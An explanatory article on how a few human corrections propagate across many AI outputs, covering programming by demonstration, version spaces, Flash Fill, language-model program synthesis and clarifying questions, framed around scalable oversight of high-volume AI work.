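# How a few human corrections generalize across many AI outputs

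## What it means to correct a few outputs and change thousands

An AI system generalizes from corrections when it uses a person's changes to one or a few of its outputs to alter other outputs that the person has not looked at. A coding assistant does this when it clears away temporary files in later projects after its user complains once about leftover ones. A spreadsheet program does it when it reformats a whole column after the user retypes two cells. Researchers have worked on the problem since the 1970s, mostly under the names "programming by demonstration" and "interactive machine learning".

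Making a few corrections apply widely has become more pressing because AI systems now produce far more than anyone reads. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and quotes an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more. When someone in that position corrects one output, the correction needs to reach every other output with the same fault. It also needs to leave the rest alone, which is harder. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes this difficulty for coding agents, which are programs that write and run code with little supervision. Users should not have to repeat a correction in every new task, but some corrections express general expectations and others hold only for one project or situation, so the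 agent has to learn both what to change and when. For example, a request to explain the important tradeoffs makes sense only when the agent is recommending something.

### Ten thousand letters

In a hypothetical example, an AI system has written 10,000 letters to a company's customers, each containing one date written in numbers. One supervisor is responsible for all of them. Reading them at a minute each would take about 167 hours, so the supervisor opens a few and, in one, changes "3/4/2026" to "March 4, 2026". The system learns the rule "read numeric dates month first" and rewrites the date in every letter. The new date is right in 9,200 letters but wrong in the other 800, which come from a British office that writes the day first. In those letters, "3/4/2026" means 3 April.

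The supervisor's edit contained no mistake, and the system's rule reproduces it exactly, but so do several other rules. Here are four of them, with the effect of each on the edited letter and on two letters the supervisor never opened.

| Rule | Edited letter, "3/4/2026" | American letter, "7/9/2026" | British letter, "7/9/2026" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal: replace "3/4/2026" with "March 4, 2026" wherever it occurs | March 4, 2026 | unchanged | unchanged |
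| Month-first: read every date month first and spell out the month | March 4, 2026 | July 9, 2026 | July 9, 2026 (wrong) |
| American-only: do the same, but only in letters from American offices | March 4, 2026 | July 9, 2026 | unchanged |
| By-office: read each date in the order its office uses and spell out the month | March 4, 2026 | July 9, 2026 | September 7, 2026 |

The supervisor wanted the by-office rule, but all four rules give the same result for the one letter the supervisor edited, so the edit gives no reason to prefer any of them. It also doesn't settle whether British customers should get "September 7" or "7 September." A rule that would explain the corrections so far is a hypothesis, and machine learning researchers call the set of all such rules in a given language a version space. A system's prior is whatever makes it prefer one of these hypotheses before it sees more evidence.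 A system whose designers had only American dates in mind might well have a prior for reading the month first.

More corrections of the same sort would help only a little. A second edit, to an American letter dated "7/9/2026", would eliminate the literal rule but not the other three. Even a hundred such edits would leave those three, because only evidence about a British letter can distinguish between them.

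The system also cannot safely learn from what the supervisor left alone. Dudley and Kristensson (2018), in *A Review of User Interface Design for Interactive Machine Learning*, point out that when a user does not assign an example to a category, this does not make it a counterexample. The supervisor passed over 9,999 letters, nearly all because there was no time to open them. Dudley and Kristensson do describe one tool that learns from what users skip. ReGroup, which sorts social-network contacts into groups, treats a contact the user skips in a list as a probable non-member. That is reasonable when the user has at least seen the contact's name.

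### Scope, and the ways of missing it

A correction is a change that a person makes to an output, or a statement of what was wrong with it, that the system should learn from. The supervisor is the person who gives corrections and is responsible for the outputs. A correction's scope is the set of outputs the supervisor meant it to cover. Propagation is the system's use of what it learned on outputs the supervisor did not correct.

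The notion of scope has a formal counterpart in research on model editing, the practice of making small, targeted changes to the behavior of a trained model. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, write $z_e$ for a description of the desired change and define its scope $S(z_e)$ as the set of inputs whose true label the edit affects. For several edits at once, the scope is the union of the individual scopes:

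$$S(Z_e)=\bigcup_{i=1}^{k} S(z_e^i)$$

Their running example is the edit "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson" (true when they wrote). It should change the answer to a rephrasing of the question, and also to "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?", whose answer is different but follows from the same fact. It should not change the answers to unrelated questions. A successful edit changes the model's behavior on all inputs in $S(z_e)$ and no others.

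Mitchell and colleagues single out "hard" inputs both inside and outside an edit's scope. A hard in-scope input requires some reasoning to get from the edit to the right answer. A hard out-of-scope input closely resembles the edited example but lies outside the scope. The British letter is an extreme case of the second kind, since its date can match the edited one exactly, and only the sender's address shows that the date should be read differently.

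This definition differs from the one for letters because "true label" presupposes a fact about which answers the edit changes. With the letters, the supervisor's intention determines which ones the correction should change, and intentions have gaps. A supervisor who has forgotten that the British office exists has no worked-out view about its dates, though they would certainly object to false ones. Mitchell and colleagues allow for a similar problem when they note that the correct scope may be unknown or ambiguous. They address it by training the editor on examples of inputs inside and outside the scope.

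A single edit can also contain parts that apply to different sets of outputs. The supervisor wants the month spelled out in all 10,000 letters, but the same edit relies on reading the first figure as the month, which is correct in only 9,200 of them.

Overgeneralization means applying a correction outside its scope. *RLVF* (2024), a paper on teaching language models from verbal feedback, uses the word in nearly the same sense, to mean applying feedback to prompts where it isn't relevant. The month-first rule overgeneralizes when the system applies it to the British letters. Undergeneralization means failing to apply a correction inside its scope, as when the literal rule leaves "7/9/2026" unchanged in an American letter. Misgeneralization covers both. In each case, the system has learned a rule that fits the corrections but differs from the intended one. One rule can err in both directions.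 A system that read every date month first, but spelled out only those it read as March dates, would miss most of the American letters and put false dates in some of the British ones.

The two errors do not cost the same. Undergeneralization usually leaves a fault where it was, and the supervisor may run into it again and correct it again, which is tedious but at least informative. Overgeneralization damages outputs that were fine before. A British customer would have read "7/9/2026" correctly as 7 September; after the change the letter gives July 9, and the customer has no reason to doubt it. (How many of the 800 letters end up wrong depends on their dates, since "5/5/2026" survives either reading.)

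### Two older fields

Programming by demonstration (PBD), also called programming by example, infers a reusable program from a user's worked examples. In the foreword to *Watch What I Do*, a 1993 collection on the subject, Alan Kay writes that Teitelman's PILOT was perhaps the earliest attempt. In the introduction to the same book, Allen Cypher calls Pygmalion, which David C. Smith wrote in 1975, the first PBD system. Cypher describes the aim of PBD as letting anyone who knows how to perform a task on a computer create a program that performs it. A macro recorder doesn't achieve this because it replays keystrokes and mouse movements literally, so it drags the wrong file once the icons have moved. A PBD system should turn "select cells A1 to A15" into something like "select every row above the total".

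To do that it has to infer what the user meant, which Cypher calls the main challenge of the field. In his example, a user selects the words "Re: meeting next week" in a mail message. The user may have meant the subject of the message, the first four words of the subject, everything but the first word of the third line, any subject that begins with "Re:", or all subjects to do with next week's meeting. The date edit was ambiguous in the same way. Pygmalion and some later systems required the user to spell out each generalization, while others infer it. In *Characterizing PBD Systems*, a chapter of the same book, Cypher, Kosbie and Maulsby judge that inferring systems are easy to instruct but give the user limited control over the output, while the rest offer more control but require more planning and effort. Cypher now writes on his home page that large language models have made his dream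 of programming by non-programmers come true. They have made it easier to say what one wants, but the instruction "spell out the dates" is no clearer about the British letters than the edit was.

In interactive machine learning, a user repeatedly inspects a model, makes a small change to one aspect of it and sees the result at once. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) contrasts this with the usual practice, in which specialists collect data, build a model, discuss it with the people who will use it, and then build another. *Interactive Machine Learning* (Wondimu, Visser and Buche, 2022) traces the idea to work in the 1980s on programs that learn a concept by asking questions. The phrase appears in the title of a report by Ware, Frank and colleagues (2000), *Interactive machine learning*, and Amershi and colleagues credit Fails and Olsen (2003) with introducing it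 to the study of human-computer interaction. Fails and Olsen's system, Crayons, trains a program to pick out an object in a picture. The user paints a few strokes to mark foreground and background, the program classifies every pixel, and the user paints again wherever the program is wrong.

In Crayons, the user's strokes cover a small part of the picture and the system extends them to the rest. This makes it a fair model of the supervisor's situation, except that the Crayons user sees the whole result at a glance, and a hand with a missing finger is hard to overlook. In *Interactive Machine Learning*, the abstract of a later talk, Olsen expected the same tight loop, with feedback in four to five seconds, to let people manage far more information than they can visualize. That may be so, but a supervisor can't check ten thousand letters at a glance.

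### Why scalable oversight depends on propagation

Scalable oversight is the name for methods of supervising AI systems whose output is too large or too difficult for people to check directly. These two problems have separate histories. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) deals with designers who know how to judge a system's behavior, perhaps by asking a person, but lack the resources to do it often. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills the task requires. Surveys tend to include both problems. *AI Alignment* (2023) lists the resources needed for frequent human evaluation and the complexity of what people have to evaluate. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) makes much the same distinction, between an agent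 that works faster than a person can review and one that works outside the reviewer's expertise. The letters involve only the problem of volume, since any clerk who knows which office sent a letter can judge its date.

When a system produces many outputs, volume alone makes oversight depend on how corrections propagate. If a supervisor checks $k$ of $n$ outputs, the quality of the other $n-k$ depends on what the system learns from those checks. Without propagation, the edit to the letter fixes only 0.01% of the output. Amodei and colleagues describe the general problem using a form of reinforcement learning (training by reward) in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts, while its designers judge it on all of them. They imagine an office-cleaning robot that should throw away stray candy wrappers but put stray cellphones aside. The robot can occasionally ask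 people whether they have lost anything, but it can't ask about every object, so it has to infer from a few answers what kinds of things belong to somebody. The harm they fear in such cases comes from misgeneralization, which they call "bad extrapolations from limited samples".

Much work on scalable oversight instead aims to help a person judge a single difficult output. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a human judge. Such methods could improve each judgment considerably. But as long as a person does the judging, each judgment takes time, and the outputs nobody reviews still depend on what the system learned from the reviewed ones.

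Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before its difficulty does, and they know of no literature on scaling oversight to large volumes. This may well be true of AI-written code and experiments. Research on programming by demonstration and interactive machine learning did study a related problem, how a few human judgments can determine many outputs, but it typically involved one user, a narrow task and results the user could look over. How much of what it found applies to language models is an open question.

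The answer depends largely on three questions that the letters raise. The first is how errors spread, because a wrong generalization spreads the same way as a right one and can reach just as many outputs. The second is what the supervisor thinks the system has learned. Someone who makes the edit, opens two more American letters and finds both dates spelled out will reasonably conclude that the system has learned to spell out dates, and may never ask whether it reads the day or the month first. The third is how anyone finds a wrong generalization. A British letter with "July 9, 2026" in it looks normal, and a reader needs the original figures and the name of the office that sent it to see the error.

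## How a system extrapolates from one or two examples

A system that learns from a correction has to choose one rule from all those that would reproduce it. *Programming by demonstration using version space algebra* (Lau, Wolfman and colleagues, 2001) describes how SMARTedit, an experimental text editor, makes this choice when it takes over a repetitive edit after the user has done the first round or two by hand. Each step of an edit is treated as a function from the editor's state before the step (the text, the cursor position, the clipboard and any selection) to its state afterwards. SMARTedit learns a step by finding that function from a few before-and-after pairs.

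Write $H$ for the hypothesis space, which contains every function the system's language can express, and $D$ for the examples so far, each a pair of an input $i$ and an output $o$. In this notation, the version space is

$$VS_{H,D}=\{h\in H : h(i)=o \text{ for every } (i,o)\in D\}$$

A new example can only shrink this set. To handle an input without a known output, SMARTedit runs every remaining function $f$ in the version space $V$ on it and collects the results:

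$$\mathrm{exec}_V(i)=\{f(i) : f\in V\}$$

If all the remaining functions agree, the answer is unambiguous, even if there are thousands of them. If they disagree, the system needs a way to choose.

### Numbering a shopping list

In Lau and colleagues' simplest example, a user wants to number a shopping list: apples, flour, butter, milk, strawberries. The user types "1. " in front of "apples" and moves the cursor to the start of "flour". These two steps make up one demonstration. The paper prints the remaining hypotheses for a different task, but its appendix defines SMARTedit's language in enough detail to work out the main ones for this list. All the hypotheses below fit the first item. The last column shows what happens to each after the user types "2. " in front of "flour" and moves to "butter".

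| Step | Hypothesis | After the second item |
|---|---|---|
| Insert | the text "1. " | eliminated |
| Insert | the line's own indentation, then "1. " | eliminated |
| Insert | the row number, then ". " | survives |
| Insert | the number of the current round, then ". " | survives |
| Move | to row 2, column 1 | eliminated |
| Move | forward seven characters | eliminated |
| Move | to just before the next "f" (or "fl", "flo" and so on) | eliminated |
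| Move | to just after the next line break | survives |
| Move | to the next row, column 1 | survives |
| Move | to the next row, three columns to the left | survives |

Two ways of producing the number remain, and they always give the same result on this list because every round of the edit moves down exactly one row. They can give different results on other tasks. One of Lau and colleagues' test tasks was to number only the lines that begin with a pound sign. In that task, the third line to be numbered may well be in row 12.

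The difference between the rules for moving the cursor is easier to miss. "Column 1" and "three columns to the left" have the same effect for items 1 to 9, where the inserted text is three characters long, so someone watching those items would have no reason to suspect a problem. But "10. " has four characters. In a longer list, the three-columns rule would then leave the cursor one place too far to the right, and item 11 would come out as something like "p11. ears".

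SMARTedit learned to number a 14-line file from one demonstration. That demonstration was also consistent with the hypothesis "insert the text '1. '", which would put "1. " on every line, so the preference for counting must have come from how the system weighted its hypotheses.

### How many demonstrations it needed

Lau and colleagues tested SMARTedit on 30 tasks and counted the demonstrations it needed before its program handled all the remaining cases correctly. Nine tasks needed one demonstration, nine needed two, nine needed three to six, two needed ten, and one needed nineteen. These figures slightly overstate the system's performance, because one of its designers gave the demonstrations and, for one task, SMARTedit was told when to leave an inner loop.

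The task that took nineteen examples was to convert an array of numbers from one file format to another, in 117 rounds. After two demonstrations, SMARTedit had a program that handled rounds 3 to 18 correctly. In round 19, the data crossed a row boundary for the first time. Two hypotheses that had agreed until then made different predictions, and the wrong one had the higher probability. Three examples would have been enough if the user had demonstrated round 19 early on. A supervisor checking this program's work in order would have seen sixteen correct results in a row, but none of them tested whether it could handle a row boundary.

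### Storing more programs than anyone could list

A version space can be far too big to write out, so Lau and colleagues build large ones from small ones using a few operations, which they call a version space algebra. One operation, the union, combines different kinds of hypothesis. SMARTedit's space of actions, for example, is a union of moving, inserting, deleting and five other kinds of action. The system stores each kind separately, so the total storage is the sum of what each kind needs.

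A join combines hypotheses into sequences or pairs. A whole program is a join of its steps, and a cursor position can be a join of a row rule and a column rule. A join is independent if any surviving hypothesis for one part can go with any surviving hypothesis for the others. The system can then store the hypotheses for each part separately, without listing the combinations. Ten steps with a hundred surviving hypotheses each make $100^{10}=10^{20}$ programs, but the system has to store only a thousand hypotheses.

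SMARTedit can store some of the parts more compactly. After the first shopping-list item, "move to just before the next 'f'" is one of 30 similar hypotheses, with search strings ranging from "f" to all of the remaining text. SMARTedit stores only the shortest and longest strings, because every string in between must also fit.

Flash Fill, the Excel feature that completes a column from an example or two, uses the same ideas on a larger scale. *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) defines its language, whose programs join fixed text and pieces of the input, with loops and conditions where needed. A 13-character output such as "March 4, 2026" can be cut into consecutive pieces in 4,096 ways, but there are only 91 possible pieces. Flash Fill works out once how to produce each piece and stores the results as a network, in which every path from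 the first character to the last is a program. *Spreadsheet Data Manipulation Using Examples* (Gulwani, Harris and Singh, 2012) adds table lookups to the language and reports that a structure of about 600 symbols typically represented $10^{20}$ expressions. *Interactive Program Synthesis* (Le, Raza and colleagues, 2017) puts the upper end for systems of this type at $10^{50}$ programs.

### Choosing among the survivors

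Even when the system stores programs compactly, an enormous number of them fit the examples, and it still has to act on one. SMARTedit gives each hypothesis a probability and adds up the probabilities of hypotheses that lead to the same output. Its designers set some of these probabilities by hand. They made searching for text more likely than counting rows and columns, and favored search strings of about five characters.

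The effect shows up in a task where the user deletes comments from a web page. The first comment happened to follow the word "sample". When SMARTedit looked for the next comment, its top guess, at 36%, was to go to the end of the word "example", as if the user were searching for the five-character string "ample". The correct guess, at 26%, was to search for the four-character marker that opens a comment. After the user picked the correct guess, SMARTedit dropped the "ample" hypothesis, and on the third comment the right position had 93%.

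Flash Fill also needs a ranking, and its designers first tried preferring the simplest program. *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example* (Singh and Gulwani, 2015) explains why this was not good enough. In one example, a user with a column of names turns "Roger" into "Mr. Roger", and more than $10^7$ programs fit. The "M" must be fixed text, because "Roger" contains no "m", but the "r" in "Mr." could be a copy of the name's last letter, in which case the next row becomes "Mn. Simon". Treating short pieces of output as fixed text would avoid this error but cause another when a user turns "Mark Sipser" into "M.Sipser", because "Louis Johnson" would then become "M.Johnson".

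Singh and Gulwani therefore trained the ranking on past tasks. They described each program by features such as the length of the copied piece and how often its search pattern occurs in practice, then adjusted each feature's weight so that some correct program would outrank every incorrect one. On 175 tasks from Excel's product team and from help forums, the average number of examples needed fell from 4.17 to 1.48. In one test on 123 tasks kept out of training, a single example was enough for 91 tasks, compared with none under the old ranking.

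This is about as clean a demonstration of the power of a prior as one could ask for. The language was the same in both conditions, and so were the examples. Only the order of preference changed. (Each task came with just five examples, so "correct" means correct on those five. A spreadsheet with ten thousand rows might be less forgiving.)

### What one or two examples can prove

There is a standard bound on how many examples a learner needs if it may return any hypothesis that fits. Suppose a hypothesis is wrong on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The chance that it still fits $m$ examples drawn at random is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is no more than $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are at most $|H|$ such hypotheses, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. To keep this below $\delta$, it is enough that

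$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

For a language of $10^{30}$ programs, an error rate of 1% and 95% confidence, the bound gives about 7,200 examples. The participants in Lau and colleagues' user study did not want to give more than one or two. For a language of only a thousand programs, the bound is still about 990 examples, because it grows with the logarithm of the size of $H$.

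The bound is so demanding because it covers the worst case, in which the learner picks the worst program that fits. A system with a good ranking does much better than that in practice. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, give a version that takes the prior into account. If a program $f$ with prior probability $p(f)$ agrees with the intended one on $N$ random inputs, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

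$$\text{error}(f) \le \frac{\ln(1/p(f)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{N}$$

If all programs are equally likely beforehand, this bound is the same as the old one. If the prior gives the right program a probability of one in ten, the number of examples needed falls from 7,200 to about 530. No prior can reduce the second term, which alone requires 300 examples, so one or two examples never come close to proving that a rule is right for 99% of inputs.

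So when Flash Fill gets a column right from one example, most of the credit belongs to the prior. The Bayesian form makes this explicit. With a prior $p(h)$ over hypotheses, the probability of $h$ after the examples $D$ is

$$p(h\mid D)=\frac{p(h)\prod_{(x,y)\in D}\mathbb{1}\{h(x)=y\}}{\sum_{g}p(g)\prod_{(x,y)\in D}\mathbb{1}\{g(x)=y\}}$$

where $\mathbb{1}\{h(x)=y\}$ is 1 if the hypothesis reproduces the example and 0 if it does not. Each example therefore either eliminates a hypothesis or leaves it alone. If two hypotheses both survive, their odds are exactly what they were before the user did anything. Chan and Cotterell prove a corresponding result for their own method, which stops as soon as one candidate has more than half the probability. It returns a wrong program exactly when some wrong candidate had a higher prior than the right one and fits every example it saw.

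These probabilities are trustworthy only if the prior is accurate. If users' intentions occur with the frequencies in the prior, rules with a posterior probability of 93% are right 93% of the time. A prior tuned on Excel help forums may come close to matching the intentions of Excel users, but it isn't guaranteed to match anyone else's.

### If the teacher chose the example on purpose

The formula above doesn't account for why the user demonstrated on one item and not another. A learner can learn more from an example by assuming the user picked it for a reason. This assumption replaces the 0-or-1 factor with $p(D\mid h)$, the probability that a user with rule $h$ in mind would give these particular examples.

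Suppose the user capitalizes "apples" on the shopping list, and two rules were equally likely beforehand. One capitalizes the fruit (apples and strawberries), and the other capitalizes all five items. Which rule the learner should now consider more likely depends on how it assumes the user chose "apples".

| Assumption about the user's choice | Chance of "apples" under the fruit rule | Chance of "apples" under the every-item rule | Resulting probability of the fruit rule |
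|---|---|---|---|
| It had nothing to do with the rule | equal | equal | 50% |
| Random, among the items the rule changes | 1/2 | 1/5 | 71% |
| Meant to be informative | 1/2 | 1/8 | 80% |

The 1/8 assumes that the user picks items in proportion to how well they would convey the intended rule. Capitalizing "flour", "butter" or "milk" would establish the every-item rule, while capitalizing either fruit would leave both rules at 50%. Someone who wanted every item capitalized would therefore probably have picked one of those three, so picking "apples" is evidence for the fruit rule. If the user then capitalizes "strawberries" as well, the probability of the fruit rule rises to 94% for a learner that assumes informative choices, but stays at 50% for one that draws no inference from the user's choice of items.

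But "apples" is also the first item on the list, and people tend to start at the top. If the user did that, the learner has drawn a confident conclusion from an accident. Gulwani concludes that one cannot expect users to give representative examples in the first round. In a help-forum exchange he considers typical, someone wanted to extract phone numbers from lines of text and sent an expert several examples that all looked alike. The expert's first program took the 12 characters after a closing bracket, which failed on a line that had no bracket. It took two more attempts to get a program that worked on the whole spreadsheet.

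When a supervisor corrects whichever outputs happen to come up, the corrections are evidence about those outputs, but the choice of outputs is very weak evidence of how widely the corrections apply. A system that treats that choice as a hint will tend to draw the scope too narrowly. Assuming that the examples were chosen to be informative makes more sense when someone has picked them to distinguish between the likely rules.

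Well-chosen questions can greatly reduce the number of answers a learner needs. Chan and Cotterell bound that number when each answer is sure to eliminate at least half of the remaining probability. If $10^{30}$ programs start out equally likely, 99 answers are enough for one program to hold more than half of the probability. If the right program starts with a probability of one in ten, three answers are enough.

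### Mistaken examples and missing rules

A strict version space cannot recover from a wrong example. If the user makes a mistake, the intended rule no longer fits the examples and the system permanently deletes it. Sometimes no other rule fits either, so the version space is empty and the problem is obvious. This could happen in SMARTedit when a user accidentally accepted a wrong guess. The user then had to start again, which the study's participants disliked. It is worse when another rule fits both the correct examples and the mistake, because the system then continues with no sign of a problem.

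SMARTedit compares states and ignores keystrokes, so it is unaffected by one common kind of slip, a typo that the user fixes before finishing the step. For mistakes that remain, Lau and colleagues suggest giving contradicted hypotheses a small probability instead of zero, though they had not built this. If a designer allows a 5% chance that any given example is wrong, a hypothesis that the example contradicts loses probability by a factor of at least 19 relative to one that fits, but later examples can raise it again.

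A learner that tolerates mistakes in this way can dismiss a genuine exception, because the two look the same. In the array task, round 19 contradicted a rule that had been right eighteen times, and such a learner would have been inclined to treat it as a user error. According to Gulwani, Flash Fill can find the likely program and report the likely mistake when most of the examples are correct, but one or two examples are too few to form a majority that would reveal a mistake.

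When no single formula covers all the examples, Flash Fill sorts them into groups and learns a condition that tells the groups apart. It can therefore learn a separate formula from a mistaken example and apply it to every row that meets the condition. Le and colleagues acknowledge that the system can group examples incorrectly.

The intended rule may also be one that the system's language cannot express. SMARTedit had no conditional statements, so it could not learn "do this to overdue accounts and that to the rest". Similarly, a program given only the date of a letter cannot learn a rule that depends on which office sent the letter. In Bayesian terms, such a rule has a prior probability of zero, which no number of examples can raise. With enough varied examples, the version space will usually become empty, showing that the language lacks the rule, but with only one or two, the system will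 probably find some other rule that fits.

Singh and Gulwani write that a more expressive language covers more tasks but requires users to give more examples to identify the one they mean. Their learned ranking was a way to avoid this trade-off, since a better prior can make up for a larger language.

### Language models

Large language models take this approach much further, without anyone writing down the hypothesis space or the prior. A model that writes Python can express almost any rule, so the hypothesis space is practically unlimited, and the prior is whatever the model learned in training.

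In *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?*, Li and Ellis (2024) tested how well language models can infer a program from examples alone. They showed a model some inputs and outputs, sampled many programs from it, and picked one of those that reproduced the examples. Models without further training did poorly. Li and Ellis then trained a coding model on a large set of problems that another model had generated from a small set of seed problems. On difficult text-editing tasks, the trained model's program passed every held-out test for 82% of problems, compared with 33% for Flash Fill.

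The model had produced a correct program for 88% of the problems. For 6%, it had produced both a correct program and incorrect ones that fit the examples, and the procedure picked an incorrect one, which is the same ranking problem Flash Fill had on a larger scale.

One of Li and Ellis's examples gives the best argument for a richer prior. From a few pairs such as "NY" and "New York", the model wrote a program containing a table of American states. A program that only cuts and pastes text from its input can't turn "AK" into "Alaska". To have Excel write "Jun 3rd, 2008", Gulwani and colleagues had to supply one table with the names of the months and another with the endings for the 31 days. A language model already contains this kind of knowledge, which removes much of the ambiguity in a single example. Infinitely many programs would still fit the example, but that matters little if nearly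 all of them have a negligible prior probability.

One argument against such a prior is that its errors are hard to explain and even harder to predict. SMARTedit's "ample" error was silly, but anyone could trace it to a preference for five-character strings and predict where it would happen next. Li and Ellis found that program length was a poor predictor of which problems their model could solve, as was the program's probability under the distribution that generated the training problems. The best predictor was the probability the trained model gave to a correct program after seeing the examples, but they admit that this mostly shifts the question to what determines that probability. The prior also depended heavily on the seed problems. A smaller version of the model scored 76% when the seeds came from the same collection as the test problems, and 59% when they came from an easier one.

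In work from November 2026, Chan and Cotterell use a language model's own probabilities as the prior and sort the programs it writes into groups that behave alike on a fixed sample of inputs. They then request the correct output for whichever input should be most informative, and stop when one group has more than half the probability. On 1,114 Python functions, this was up to 22 percentage points more accurate than letting the model choose its own questions, although one of the six models did worse with it. The highest accuracy was still only 41.5%.

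Chan and Cotterell trace part of the shortfall to overconfidence. With every model they tried, the group ranked most likely at the outset was right far less often than its probability implied. An overconfident prior is especially harmful here because questioning stops once one group has a clear lead, and a wrong group can have that lead from the start. They caution that the functions came from programming exercises, and that the models' priors might better match the rules people have in mind when they correct something.

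Neither paper gives much evidence of how often the best current models would get such tasks right, because Chan and Cotterell used open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and Li and Ellis's work is two years old. Stronger models surely write valid programs more often and make more sensible guesses. But they still have to guess whenever two sensible rules fit the same correction, and most work in this area has avoided that situation. *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction* (2025) observes that earlier studies mostly assumed enough examples to determine a single program.

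Both views are probably right. A better prior leads to fewer wrong generalizations from the same number of corrections. It also means the remaining errors fall mostly on cases that are unusual compared with the training data, like round 19 of the array task, so a supervisor who samples a few ordinary outputs is unlikely to see them.

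## Choosing which outputs to correct and what form the correction takes

A supervisor who corrects whatever comes up will mostly correct ordinary outputs, which seldom show which of several plausible rules the system has learned. Only 8% of the 10,000 letters are British, so someone who opens 20 at random has a 19% chance of seeing no British letter, and someone who opens five has a 66% chance. The supervisor can do better by looking for outputs where the plausible rules would give different results. The form of the correction matters too, because a retyped date conveys less about the intended rule than a sentence explaining that rule.

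### Letters that tell the rules apart

An input is distinguishing if two hypotheses that fit the corrections so far give different outputs for it. Four rules fitted the supervisor's original edit, and the table shows the output each would give for four unopened letters. The last column gives the average information in the supervisor's answer, if the four rules are equally likely.

| Letter | Literal | Month-first | American-only | By-office | Information |
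|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American, "7/9/2026" | unchanged | July 9 | July 9 | July 9 | 0.81 bits |
| British, "5/5/2026" | unchanged | May 5 | unchanged | May 5 | 1 bit |
| British, "7/9/2026" | unchanged | July 9 | unchanged | September 7 | 1.5 bits |
| British, "25/12/2026" | unchanged | error: no month 25 | unchanged | December 25 | 1.5 bits |

The date 25/12/2026 is the easiest to notice because the month-first rule fails on it, but correcting the letter containing it leaves two possible rules. One is the by-office rule. The other is a fifth rule that also fits the original edit: read the month first unless the first number is above 12, in which case read the day first. This fifth rule gets 25/12/2026 right but still turns a British "7/9/2026" into July 9, so correcting the "7/9/2026" letter leaves only the by-office rule.

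### Asking about the least predictable answer

A system can look for distinguishing inputs itself and ask the supervisor about them. Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Information-theoretic User Interaction*, give a rule for choosing the question. It uses entropy, $\mathrm{En}=-\sum p\log_2 p$, which measures uncertainty in bits: two equally likely possibilities make one bit, and four make two. If $h$ is the unknown intended rule and $h(x)$ is its output on input $x$, then on average

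$$\mathrm{En}(h\mid h(x))=\mathrm{En}(h)-\mathrm{En}(h(x))$$

The uncertainty that remains after the answer is the uncertainty before it minus the uncertainty about the answer itself. The most informative question is therefore the one whose answer the system is least able to predict. With four equally likely rules, the system starts with two bits of uncertainty. A question about the British "7/9/2026" removes 1.5 of them on average, because two rules predict no change and the other two predict different dates. (With the fifth rule included, this question and the one about 25/12/2026 still score the same. The formula averages over all possible answers, and only the answer this particular supervisor would give makes one question better than the other.)

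Tiwari and colleagues' learner picks the best next question each time because finding the shortest series of questions is computationally intractable in general. It also can't list every program that fits the examples, so it takes some of the highest-ranked programs and some random ones, runs them all on the available inputs, and asks about the input where their outputs vary most.

Tiwari and colleagues tested this on 791 text-transformation tasks with a simulated user. When the learner asked no questions, the simulated user had to find and correct a wrong output 4,840 times. When it asked questions, this fell to between 139 and 193 times in the versions that grouped similar inputs, but those versions also asked between 276 and 783 questions about outputs that were already right. A version that considered nearly all the inputs stopped on a wrong program only three times, but asked 5,082 needless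 questions. The researchers consider a missed error worse than a needless question, since the user may stop there and use a wrong program. A needless question only requires a confirmation, though enough of them will irritate people. The simulated user never overlooked a wrong output, but a supervisor with 10,000 letters will overlook most of them, so the case for asking questions is stronger than these figures suggest.

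A system using this method cannot ask about a hypothesis it never considered, as one of Tiwari and colleagues' examples illustrates. A user shows that "12 in" should become "12", and the data also contains "8 in" and "30 cm". Almost any program learned from that example would turn "30 cm" into "30". Because the programs agree, asking the user about "30 cm" appears worthless, even though the user may want centimeters converted to inches. In the letters example, the system would not consider the by-office rule if its language had no way to refer to offices.

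Tiwari and colleagues address this by grouping inputs by appearance and drawing candidate questions from every group, so that a length in centimeters is at least considered. In their implementation, however, the learner still stops when its top-ranked programs agree on the best candidate. To be sure of catching "30 cm", a designer would have to make the system show one member of each group even when the programs agree, much as outlier highlighting shows the results that look unlike the rest.

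Using a language model to propose the hypotheses widens the range of possible questions, but Chan and Cotterell point out that the programs sampled from it may not include the intended one. They compared several ways of choosing questions within their method. Choosing by entropy guaranteed 0.70 to 0.99 bits of information per question, compared with 0.31 to 0.52 for random or deliberately varied choices, and needed the fewest rounds. The final programs were about equally accurate however the questions were chosen, so better questions saved work but did not make up for the models' overconfidence.

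### Clarifying questions in use

Mayer, Soares and colleagues (2015), in *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example*, tested clarifying questions on people. Their tool, FlashProg, extracts data from text files and builds on the technology behind Flash Fill. They compared three interfaces:

- In the basic one, users highlighted examples in the file and looked over the result.
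- Another added program browsing. Users could read the learned program in paraphrased English and replace any part of it with one of five alternatives.
- The third added clarifying questions. FlashProg compared its top-ranked program with up to ten variants on the user's own file, found a place where two of them disagreed, and asked what it should highlight there. In a list of authors, for instance, it might ask whether to take "D. Richards" or "C. D. Richards".

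The 29 people who finished the study each did three extraction tasks, one with each interface. Mayer and colleagues counted errors at 31 checkpoints they had picked beforehand. People made fewer errors with clarifying questions than with the basic interface (p = 0.01), and also with program browsing (p = 0.06), and neither addition detectably changed how long they took. Mayer and colleagues call both improvements significant, although 0.06 is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The two additions did not differ significantly from each other.

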